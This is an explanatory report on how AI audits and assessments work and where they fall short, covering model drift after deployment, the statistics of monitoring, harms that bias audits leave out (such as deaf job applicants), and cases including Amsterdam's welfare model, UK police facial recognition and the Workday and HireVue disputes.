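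The Act let companies keep paying their own auditors but added many rules. It created the PCAOB, which must inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It barred auditors from selling their audit clients certain services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems. Independent directors, not managers, hire a listed company's auditor. The lead partner must step aside after five years, and if a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm can't audit that client for a year. Investors who lose money can also sue an auditor that approved false accounts in a share offering. Inspectors still regularly find audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

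AI assessments have some of these protections, but unevenly. Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work and can withdraw their accreditation. Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports need a licence, and other accountants review their work. A specialist firm that audits hiring tools may have no inspector. New York City's law relies on such firms, and the state Comptroller found potential violations, including problems with the firms' independence.

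Liability is the larger difference. An investor can point to a collapsed share price, and securities law gives them someone to sue. An applicant rejected by a biased tool may never learn that the tool existed, has no contract with the auditor, and probably never saw the report. Assurance contracts also commonly limit what the auditor owes to anyone other than the client. The client could sue, but has little reason to if it got the pass it wanted. The comparison with financial auditing therefore supports introducing inspection and liability in AI auditing, but gives little reason to trust current audits that lack them.

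*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their auditors. The two-year experiment covered industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

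The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than fairness in hiring. But a city or state that requires AI audits could copy most of the arrangement and fund the pool with a levy on employers or vendors.

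## How long does a finding stay true after deployment?

An independent auditor's finding can be correct on the day of the audit and wrong a few months later. The usual name for this is drift, a change after deployment in a system, its inputs or its setting that makes earlier test results out of date. A hiring tool whose software is unchanged since its audit can still produce different outcomes if different people apply, or if recruiters stop reading past the first page of results.

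### How a correct finding goes out of date

The people a tool assesses may differ from those in the test data. Amsterdam trained a model on past investigations to pick out welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. When the model began scoring every new applicant, it flagged too many. The inputs can also change while the people stay the same. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of a hospital whose new laboratory instruments produce different readings.

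In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, if a treatment improves, patients are less likely to die than last year's patients with the same readings, so a model trained on last year's patients overstates the risk. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) cites a model for predicting deaths in intensive care, whose performance changed over time, as an example of how new patients and new ways of caring for them can affect a model's performance.

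A vendor's update can make old test results obsolete. British police compare images of suspects with custody photos in the Police National Database, and the system got a new search algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests a year later found seven times as many correct matches. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men, a problem earlier versions shared.

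A deployer can change a system's results by moving a threshold, as police chiefs did with the same system. In September 2024, they learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the confidence required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month, so a favourable fairness finding at the higher threshold would have stayed true for about a month.

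The way staff rely on a tool may also change over time. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland that compared their colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for other examinations. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group and covered only the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations and found no significant loss of skill once the doctors stopped using the tool. Their margin of error allows for a small decline, but probably not one as large as in Poland. An assessor who gives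 credit for human review should therefore check periodically that the reviewers still catch mistakes.

A finding about an AI agent can also become outdated when the deployer gives the agent new tools. Suppose a customer-service agent passes its tests while it can only draft refunds for staff to approve, and the deployer then lets it issue refunds and look up home addresses. A customer who tricks the agent could previously get a bad draft, but can now get money or someone's address, even though the model is identical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops with more than 250 participants, records a similar concern. Participants found it hard to make sure they could monitor vendors' new features before switching them on.

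### When results in use differed from the tests

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias more thoroughly than most cities. The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of people in each group. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, the gap nearly disappeared. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city cited the bias analysis as an advantage of the coming pilot.

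From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city shelved the model that November. Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess flags by a low threshold, but found the reversal harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

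Essex Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software on video recorded in London in 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software recognised 89% of the people it should have at a match threshold of 55, which Essex uses. When University of Cambridge researchers paid actors to walk past the force's own cameras, the system recognised 50.7% at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

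Both figures may be right. Even in the laboratory's test, the rate varied from 84% to 93% depending on place and day. Light and camera position could explain part of the difference. A buyer who had seen only the 89% figure would have expected far too much of the system in Essex.

The two studies also differ on bias. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than others, while the laboratory found no statistically significant difference. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* adds that four of the six people whom the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had the same risk of being misidentified, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six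 cases are few, but they fit poorly with the statement in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and resumed them in April 2026 at the same threshold. Its supplier says it has since improved the algorithm to reduce the disparity, so the published tests may describe an older version. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays the company's announcement that scans of 353,000 faces after deployments resumed produced no false matches.

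The absence of false alerts among 353,000 faces is weak evidence of improvement. The force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) records four false alerts among about 2.59 million faces before the pause. At that rate, 353,000 faces would produce 0.55 false alerts on average, and none 58% of the time. The announcement also can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, because in live use nobody knows they were there.

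Kopanitsa's own study comes closer to isolating drift, because it covers four hospital AI systems whose developers left the models and thresholds unchanged. None reliably kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration often declined before risk ranking did, so a model could still put the sickest patients first while giving them the wrong probabilities. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data were available, and when, than with changes in the patients. All four systems belonged to one healthcare organisation, and the study was observational, so it can't prove what caused the decline.

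An older case shows that a bad finding can also go out of date. Hundreds of US hospitals used software from Epic, a health-records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an outside validation in 2021 gave the model an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* notes that this performance was worse than earlier reports had suggested.

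Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four US health systems, but still many false alarms. The old version's AUC of 0.63 is therefore weak evidence of how the new one performs, and a hospital can't assume that it will get 0.92.

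Nobody knows how common such changes are among commercial products. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of real tools that will get worse.

### What monitoring measures

Monitoring means continuing to measure a system while people use it. For a hiring tool, it might cover:

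| Measure | Example | When the data arrive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications with no work history | At once | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Performance | Share of recommended hires who do the job well | Months later | Suitable people whom the tool rejected |
| Group disparities | Impact ratio for women | Once enough people have applied | Changes in small groups |
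| Complaints and incidents | Applicants who report a mistaken rejection | When somebody notices and reports it | People who don't know a tool rejected them |

Performance is the most direct measure of whether a finding still holds, but measuring it requires records of actual outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that this makes performance better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. In the four hospital systems, late and missing inputs gave earlier warning than outcome records did. They are also easy to count, so most deployers could start by tracking them.

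An average can hide a decline in one group, so the monitor should also calculate each measure by group. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Participants in NIST's workshops expected only unhappy people to respond to automatic feedback requests.

Many deployers may not monitor their systems at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

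### One statistic for shifts in inputs

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's applicants resemble those in the original data. The monitor divides people into bands and compares the shares:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people in band *i* at the time of the test, qᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a hiring tool's applicants have become less experienced:

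| Years of experience | At the audit | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| 2 to under 5 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 5 to under 10 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 10 or more | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.139 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. By that standard, the change in these applicants is small.

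*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that fixed cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) can mislead because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the sample size and the number of bands. With *k* bands and samples of *n* and *m* people from an unchanged population, the PSI averages roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bands and two samples of 100, the average is 0.18, so the monitor would usually report a small change that hadn't happened. With samples of 10,000, the average is 0.0018, and the PSI could stay well below the 0.1 alarm threshold even after a real shift.

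The PSI also doesn't show whether a shift matters, since the tool may handle inexperienced applicants well. If the vendor updates the model while the applicants stay the same, the PSI for their experience will be zero however much the scores change. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites research showing that many practical methods for detecting shifts "fail quietly", and sensibly concludes that developers must test the detector too.

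### How long a disparity can go unnoticed

Even a good monitor needs enough cases. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women when the auditor tests it, an impact ratio of 0.90. The women's rate then falls to 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.75. The number of people needed in each group to tell 30% from 40% is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7] ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 is for a significance test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning the test has a one-in-five chance of missing a gap of this size. If 60 men and 60 women apply each month, the employer needs about six months of data. By then the tool will have selected about 21 fewer women than it would have at the old rate.

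That calculation only tests whether men and women now have different rates. To show that the women's rate has fallen from 36% to 30%, the employer would need about 960 women from before the change and another 960 from after it, which means waiting 16 months. An employer with 3,000 applicants of each sex a month could detect the gap between men and women in about four days, while one with five of each would need nearly six years.

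Checking the data more often has limited benefit. If an employer repeats the test ten times as its data grows, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%, unless it uses a stricter limit for each test. A small employer might do better to pool data with the vendor's other clients, although pooled data can hide a problem at one of them. It could also run paired applications through the tool without waiting for real applicants.

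### How often to look again

The services on sale differ greatly in how often they return to a system. If a fault begins at a random moment, the average wait for the next check is half the interval between checks:

| Service | Interval | Average wait | What the assessor looks at again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off assessment | None | No later check | Nothing |
| New York bias audit | One year | 6 months | Selection or scoring rates |
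| ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance visit | One year or less | Up to 6 months | Parts of the management system |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | Three months | 6–7 weeks | An AI agent's behaviour |
| Continuous monitoring | Minutes to days | Minutes to days | Whatever the monitor measures |

These waits don't include the time needed to collect enough data. In the example above, a quarterly check of that quarter's 180 men and 180 women would detect the gap only about half the time.

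A yearly audit has enough data but can hide a recent decline by averaging it with earlier results. If men are selected at a rate of 40% all year, and women at 36% in the first half and 30% in the second, the women's rate for the whole year is 33%, assuming steady numbers of applicants. The yearly ratio is then 0.825, above the four-fifths threshold, although the ratio has been 0.75 for the last six months. Auditors should therefore report results by quarter as well as by year.

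A seller who offers "continuous monitoring" may mean only that a dashboard is always on. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A buyer should ask how often someone reads the results and who can switch the tool off.

### What should trigger a new assessment

A fixed schedule is a poor way to time retests after deliberate changes. The deployer usually knows when it is about to move a threshold, start using a tool in another country or give an agent access to payments, so it can order new tests before the change takes effect. It often won't know about a vendor's update unless the contract requires notice, so it should ask for that, along with version numbers and the option to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

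The new assessment can be much smaller than the original. If a threshold changes, the auditor needs to measure selection and error rates at the new setting but needn't interview the risk committee again. If an agent gains new permissions, the auditor needs to test what it can now do. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu requires no reassessment. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of any change to the scanner, workflow, software or model, and repeating the validation if that assessment justifies it. The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system.

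Other triggers have to come from monitoring, because changes such as a shift in the applicant pool happen without anyone deciding on them. The same review suggests setting warning and stop limits in advance. For a hiring tool, a warning might be a sudden rise in missing data, several similar complaints or an impact ratio below 0.85, and would lead to an investigation. A stop might be a serious incident or a confirmed disparity, and would suspend the tool. The exact numbers are debatable, but the deployer should choose them before it sees the results, because otherwise it can dismiss every bad quarter as an exception.

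The people who rely on the old finding also have to learn of the problem. Police chiefs knew about the bias in the Police National Database in September 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, first heard of it more than a year later, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). An auditor that has issued a certificate could also be left uninformed, so its contract should require the client to report such problems.

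### What providers offer for drift

The large firms now mention drift in their marketing. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* lists "model drift" among the risks a company should address and offers an AI Risk Report "at the right cadence for your stakeholders", but doesn't specify how often. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) describes services that test models and monitor agents' behaviour. KPMG also sells "real-time systems assessments" of AI updates, but these look for changes that affect controls over financial reporting, so they could miss an update that made a hiring tool less fair.

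Neither description includes evidence that the service catches drift, such as how many known faults it found, how quickly it found them, or how many false alarms it raised. The market for monitoring software is growing fast, and NIST's workshops suggest that buyers there also lack evidence that the products work. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of vetted tools as a gap.

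*AEGIS*, a framework for overseeing medical AI that changes over time, went through 11 rounds of assessment on public sepsis data. In each round, it compared the model's performance and a drift score with preset limits and produced a decision about deployment. The test shows that the rules can work together on stored data, but not that they would catch a real problem in a working hospital.

A provider could produce better evidence without waiting for an accident. It could take a client's old records, secretly lower one group's selection rate from 36% to 30% in some of them, and publish how long its monitor took to detect the change. It should also run the monitor on unaltered records, since a monitor that raises an alarm every week would pass the first test.

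## Which harms to people and their rights do the ratings leave out?

Retesting a system on time helps only with the harms that someone chose to measure. A bias audit of a hiring tool usually compares results by race and sex, and a risk score often focuses on how a failure would hurt the client. Both may leave out the harm to an applicant who can't hear the questions in a video interview.

### How a harm drops out

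The simplest reason is missing data. Under New York City's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors use the race and sex categories that employers already report to the federal government. Disability data are much scarcer. ORCAA, a consultancy that audited the interview vendor HireVue, notes in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that employers often don't collect them from applicants. One reason is that US employers may not ask about disabilities before making a conditional job offer, as the ACLU (2026) points out in announcing a complaint against another vendor. This restriction helps protect disabled applicants from discrimination by employers, but it also makes it hard to test whether hiring software discriminates against them.

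Other harms, including those to privacy, have no agreed measure, and harm to dignity is even harder to quantify. An assessor can count leaked interview recordings but can't use that count to decide whether an employer should record applicants' faces and voices at all. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about data security because cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise, and HireVue's security certificates wouldn't have shown whether the recordings should be made either. *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), a report from the American privacy group EPIC, describes harms from unchecked collection of personal data. These harms can occur without a leak.

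Ratings can leave out harms to people who aren't the client's customers. Job applicants don't pay the vendor of a hiring tool, so rejecting the wrong people costs the vendor money only if employers notice. Harms to workers can also be overlooked. Suppose a retailer's chatbot answers the easy questions and passes only the angry customers to staff, whose hourly targets stay the same. Waiting times fall and the chatbot gets a low risk score, even though the staff's jobs are much worse.

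Harm can also come from the whole decision process. Suppose two benefits offices use the same tool, and it wrongly refuses 200 people a year in each. One office has an appeals team that corrects 160 of the refusals within a week, and the other has no appeals. The tool's error rate is the same in both offices, but the first leaves 40 people without money they are owed and the second leaves 200.

### An interview tool that passes

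Suppose an automated interview tool assesses 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and advances 1,000 of the men and 960 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.96, and the ratios for race are just as good, so the tool passes. Ten of the women are deaf. The recorded questions have no captions, so these women have to guess what they are being asked, and the tool rejects them all.

If the tool had worked as well for the ten deaf women as for the other women, about five of them would have advanced and the ratio would have been 0.965. No auditor would notice the difference. If the ten women give up before finishing, they get no score and disappear from the data. The ratio is then 960 ÷ 1,990 divided by 0.5, which is also 0.965, the same figure as if the tool had worked as well for them as for the other women.

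After ORCAA's audit raised the question of applicants giving up, HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment once they had started. HireVue's data couldn't show who gave up before starting.

A recent audit has the same gap. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) presents BABL AI's audit of a tool that interviews applicants and helps assess their answers. The tool passed on sex, race and age, with every ratio above 0.9. Eightfold did the testing itself. It had real interviews from 2,880 people, but it didn't know the sex of 1,235 of them, and it inferred everyone's age, putting only 121 over 40. It had too little real data on race, so it used a language model to simulate applicants, with names chosen to suggest each group. The race test therefore couldn't measure how the tool handles real people's accents or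 dialects.

Eightfold deserves credit for publishing a list of the characteristics that the audit did not assess, which include disability, religion, pregnancy and several others. The audit therefore contains no evidence on whether a deaf applicant would have trouble with the tool.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman, says an automated interview kept her from being promoted. She had worked for the software company Intuit for more than five tax seasons when she applied to be a seasonal manager. In March 2025, Public Justice, a legal group that represents her with the ACLU and others, announced a complaint against Intuit and HireVue to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal EEOC (Public Justice, 2025).

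According to the complaint, D.K. asked for a person to caption the interview, and Intuit refused because HireVue's software had subtitles. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that she alleges she found no subtitling option when the interview began and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* instead reports that many of the questions lacked subtitles. Her lawyers also argue that HireVue's software transcribes a deaf accent badly and then scores the faulty transcript. Intuit turned her down and sent her feedback that included advice to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she calls the comment "deeply offensive", a harm that an impact ratio would not measure.

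Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. No decision by either agency has been reported.

Bias audits would probably have missed the problem whether HireVue or D.K. is right. If HireVue is right, there was no AI score to audit. HireVue's *What’s the NYC hiring law?* advises customers that New York's law doesn't apply to them if they use only video interviewing, but missing captions exclude a deaf applicant whether software or a person judges her answers. If D.K. is right, an audit by race and sex could still have found no problem. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which covers assessments for interns and graduates, has no figures on disability and had too little data on Native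 Americans to report a result.

ORCAA's audit did better because ORCAA asked people how the tool could fail. It interviewed groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, as well as HireVue's staff, a client and a researcher. The interviews raised the concern that candidates with speech disorders might find video recording disconcerting. One of HireVue's planned remedies was to encourage candidates to ask the employer about alternatives before starting. This works only if the employer agrees, and D.K. alleges that Intuit refused her request. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of how its remedies were progressing.

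The ACLU's complaint of October 2026 concerns Emotify, a test sold by Criteria Corporation that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and so probably counts as a medical examination, which an employer may not require before a conditional offer. If a regulator agrees, using the test at that stage would be unlawful no matter how good its impact ratios were.

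### Mobley v. Workday

Harm is hard to establish when a vendor and hundreds of employers share the decision, as in the largest American case about AI hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

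In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) says members would have to sue individually if she breaks up the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

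Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post on the filings, reports Workday's argument that it is a vendor and made none of the decisions, because employers switch on and configure the features and their recruiters choose whom to reject. Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. That may be true, but applicants rarely have a way to find out, which was also a problem with New York's complaints system.

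Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company had to hand over contain no ages. Neither side can therefore use those data to show whether older applicants did worse.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence. The relevant comparison is how often older and younger applicants got those outcomes.

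### Why a good average doesn't help the person harmed

Averaging makes sense for a company's own money. If one of its AI tools loses £1 million and the others earn £2 million, the owners are still ahead because they both bear the loss and receive the gain. When an AI tool affects people's rights, the gain and the loss usually go to different people.

Suppose 10,000 applicants rate how easy an interview tool is to use. Of these, 9,980 give it 90 out of 100, and the 20 deaf applicants, who can't use it at all, give it 0. The average rating is 89.8, but the tool's convenience for the other applicants doesn't help the deaf applicants.

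Multiplying likelihood by impact has a similar problem, because the score depends on whose likelihood of harm the assessor uses. The tool excludes 0.2% of applicants, which an assessor could put in the lowest of the UK toolkit's likelihood bands. Even with the highest impact score, the risk score is then 1 × 5 = 5 out of 25. For a deaf applicant, exclusion is certain, so the score is 5 × 5 = 25.

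DCI's pooled HireVue audit took a type of average of the employers' ratios. If nine employers had a ratio of 1.0 and the tenth had 0.5, that average would be 0.93.

Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, endorsed in 2011, a company cannot offset a failure to respect rights with good works elsewhere. It judges how severe a harm is by its gravity, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Not every right is absolute. American disability law, for example, excuses an employer from an accommodation that would cause it undue hardship. But the employer has to justify the refusal on the facts of the applicant's case and cannot rely on a high average satisfaction score.

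### Assessments that start with the people affected

Three newer instruments begin by asking whom a system could hurt:

| | Article 27 of the EU AI Act | HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance | Nobody, unless a government adopts it as a rule | Nobody; it is guidance |
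| What it asks | How and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who oversees it, and what happens if things go wrong | Whether AI suits the problem, who could be affected, what they think, and how to prevent or remedy harm | What benefits and harms the system could bring to individuals, groups and society, including through failure or misuse |
| How severity is judged | No set scale | Gravity, number of people, reversibility and probability | The organisation sets its own scales and thresholds |
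| Does anyone outside check it? | The deployer sends the results to a regulator, but needs no approval | Not by default | Not by default |

The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is the only one of the three that is compulsory in itself. It applies before a deployer first uses a high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. Because the EU postponed the rules for sensitive uses, the duty starts in December 2027. The deployer must describe its arrangements for complaints, so the assessment covers whether people can contest a decision, which an impact ratio does not measure. Public authorities must also put a summary of the assessment in an EU database.

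But most private employers don't have to do it. A public hospital that interviews applicants with AI will need an assessment, while a supermarket using the same tool generally won't. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The deployer also depends on what the vendor discloses. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that many organisations have trouble getting AI developers and vendors to provide the information they need for impact assessments.

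HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in 2024, gives affected people a much larger role. For the interview tool, the team would first ask whether an automated interview is a sensible way to choose staff. It would then consult applicants, including deaf applicants, who could quickly point out the missing captions. Losing a chance at a job is serious for the applicant, though it affects few people, and the employer can reverse it only if it finds out before filling the post. The team would therefore plan another way to apply and a way to complain. Companies can skip the consultation without breaking any rule unless their government requires it.

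ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on AI impact assessments published in 2025, is the easiest to fit into a company's existing paperwork, and the company controls most of the assessment. For example, the company could set a reporting threshold so high that senior managers never hear about a harm to 0.2% of applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks that the company does these assessments, but not whether their findings are right.

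All three are better at finding a harm than at measuring it. None produces a pass mark, so a buyer can't easily use them to compare two vendors.

### Whom auditors ask

Before New York's law took effect, few auditors could show that they had involved the people at risk. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Fifty-six respondents had taken part in an audit, some as employees auditing their own company's systems.

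Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) considered it critical. Only two linked to a method that showed such involvement. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the difference, because few auditors shared any documents.

Nearly eight in ten of the auditors surveyed checked accuracy or fairness statistics, 59% checked security, privacy and consent, and about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal. Age, race and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half considered. An executive at the hiring-software company pymetrics said that clients had no legal duty to test for effects on very small groups, and that the sample sizes were a real problem.

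Asking people is also of little use if the client ignores the answers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 80% of the auditors they surveyed had recommended changes that nobody made. An internal auditor at a social media company had attended many sticky-note workshops but had never seen the results applied to the model, the code or the data. Most respondents were American, and the percentages may have changed since the survey, which is more than four years old.

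The Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar criticism of newer proposals in September 2026. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its first example is New York's law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

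### Does a bigger gap matter more?

Auditors usually treat the largest disparity as the most urgent. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested whether the public agrees. They had a language model play people of different races, gender identities and political views, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For instance, every non-binary character chose to make a name tag instead of taking a printed one. The team then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a bias review.

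The size of the gap predicted people's priorities only for political views, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.26). The correlations for race (0.04) and gender identity (0.06) were too small to distinguish from zero. People gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases in which every member of a group made the same choice, a pattern some of them recognised as stereotyping.

This is a good reason not to rank harms by size alone, but participants' judgments are a poor replacement for the ratio. Two participants shown the same pair agreed only about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted stereotypes they believed. The model's female characters were more likely than its male ones to set off a siren at a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. Participants gave cases about gender identity the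 lowest priority overall, even though the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as all alike. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend including the affected communities and recording dissent. Because they deliberately used role-play to search for disparities, their study doesn't show how often deployed systems stereotype people.

### The case for a narrow audit

Auditors can reasonably reply that an audit is reliable because its scope is narrow enough to test, and that an auditor who promised to cover every harm would probably cover most of them badly. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same impact ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether an interview respects an applicant's dignity. ORCAA observes that clear legal standards such as the four-fifths rule are easier to audit, while much other fairness work has no checklist.

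The reply justifies a narrow test, but it doesn't explain why the test should be about race and sex alone. Several of the omitted harms have narrow tests of their own:

| Harm | Something an auditor could test |
|---|---|
| Disability | Every question has accurate captions, and applicants who ask for another format get it in time |
| Age | The impact ratio for people over 40, based on ages that applicants volunteer |
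| Privacy | The company deletes recordings by the date it promised |
| No chance to contest | A person with power to change the result reviews each complaint within ten days |
| Workers' conditions | Logs show that staff have enough time to review the tool's decisions |
| Stereotyping | The tool's written feedback stays the same when only the applicant's group changes |
| Dignity | No adequate test; ask rejected applicants and publish a summary of their answers |

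Small groups are also less of an obstacle here than in a bias audit. An auditor needs hundreds of people to detect a moderate gap in selection rates, but one deaf tester is enough to discover that a video has no captions. It is harder to show that deaf applicants won't have trouble with the interview. Even if 20 deaf testers all finish it without trouble, up to about 14% of deaf applicants could still have trouble.

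When an auditor tests only for race and sex, the result should include that limit. Eightfold's page opens by reporting that its tool passed, shows four "PASS" labels and puts the list of what the audit didn't assess near the bottom. "Passed for sex, race and age; not tested for disability" would fit in the same space as the labels.

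## How are an auditor's findings checked?

Even a careful label such as "passed for sex, race and age" asks the reader to trust that the auditor got those three results right. Outsiders can test an assessment in five ways:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the auditor's calculations | The arithmetic is right, and the report describes the method well enough to follow | Whether the data and method suit the question |
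| Have a second auditor assess the same system | The result doesn't depend on who did the work | Whether both auditors are wrong |
| Plant known faults | How many faults the auditor catches, and how many false alarms it raises | Whether it would catch other kinds of fault |
| Compare ratings with later incidents | Better-rated systems do less harm | Whether the assessment made the difference |
| Check that the score measures what its name says | A "fairness" score reflects fairness | Whether the buyer needed to know about something else |

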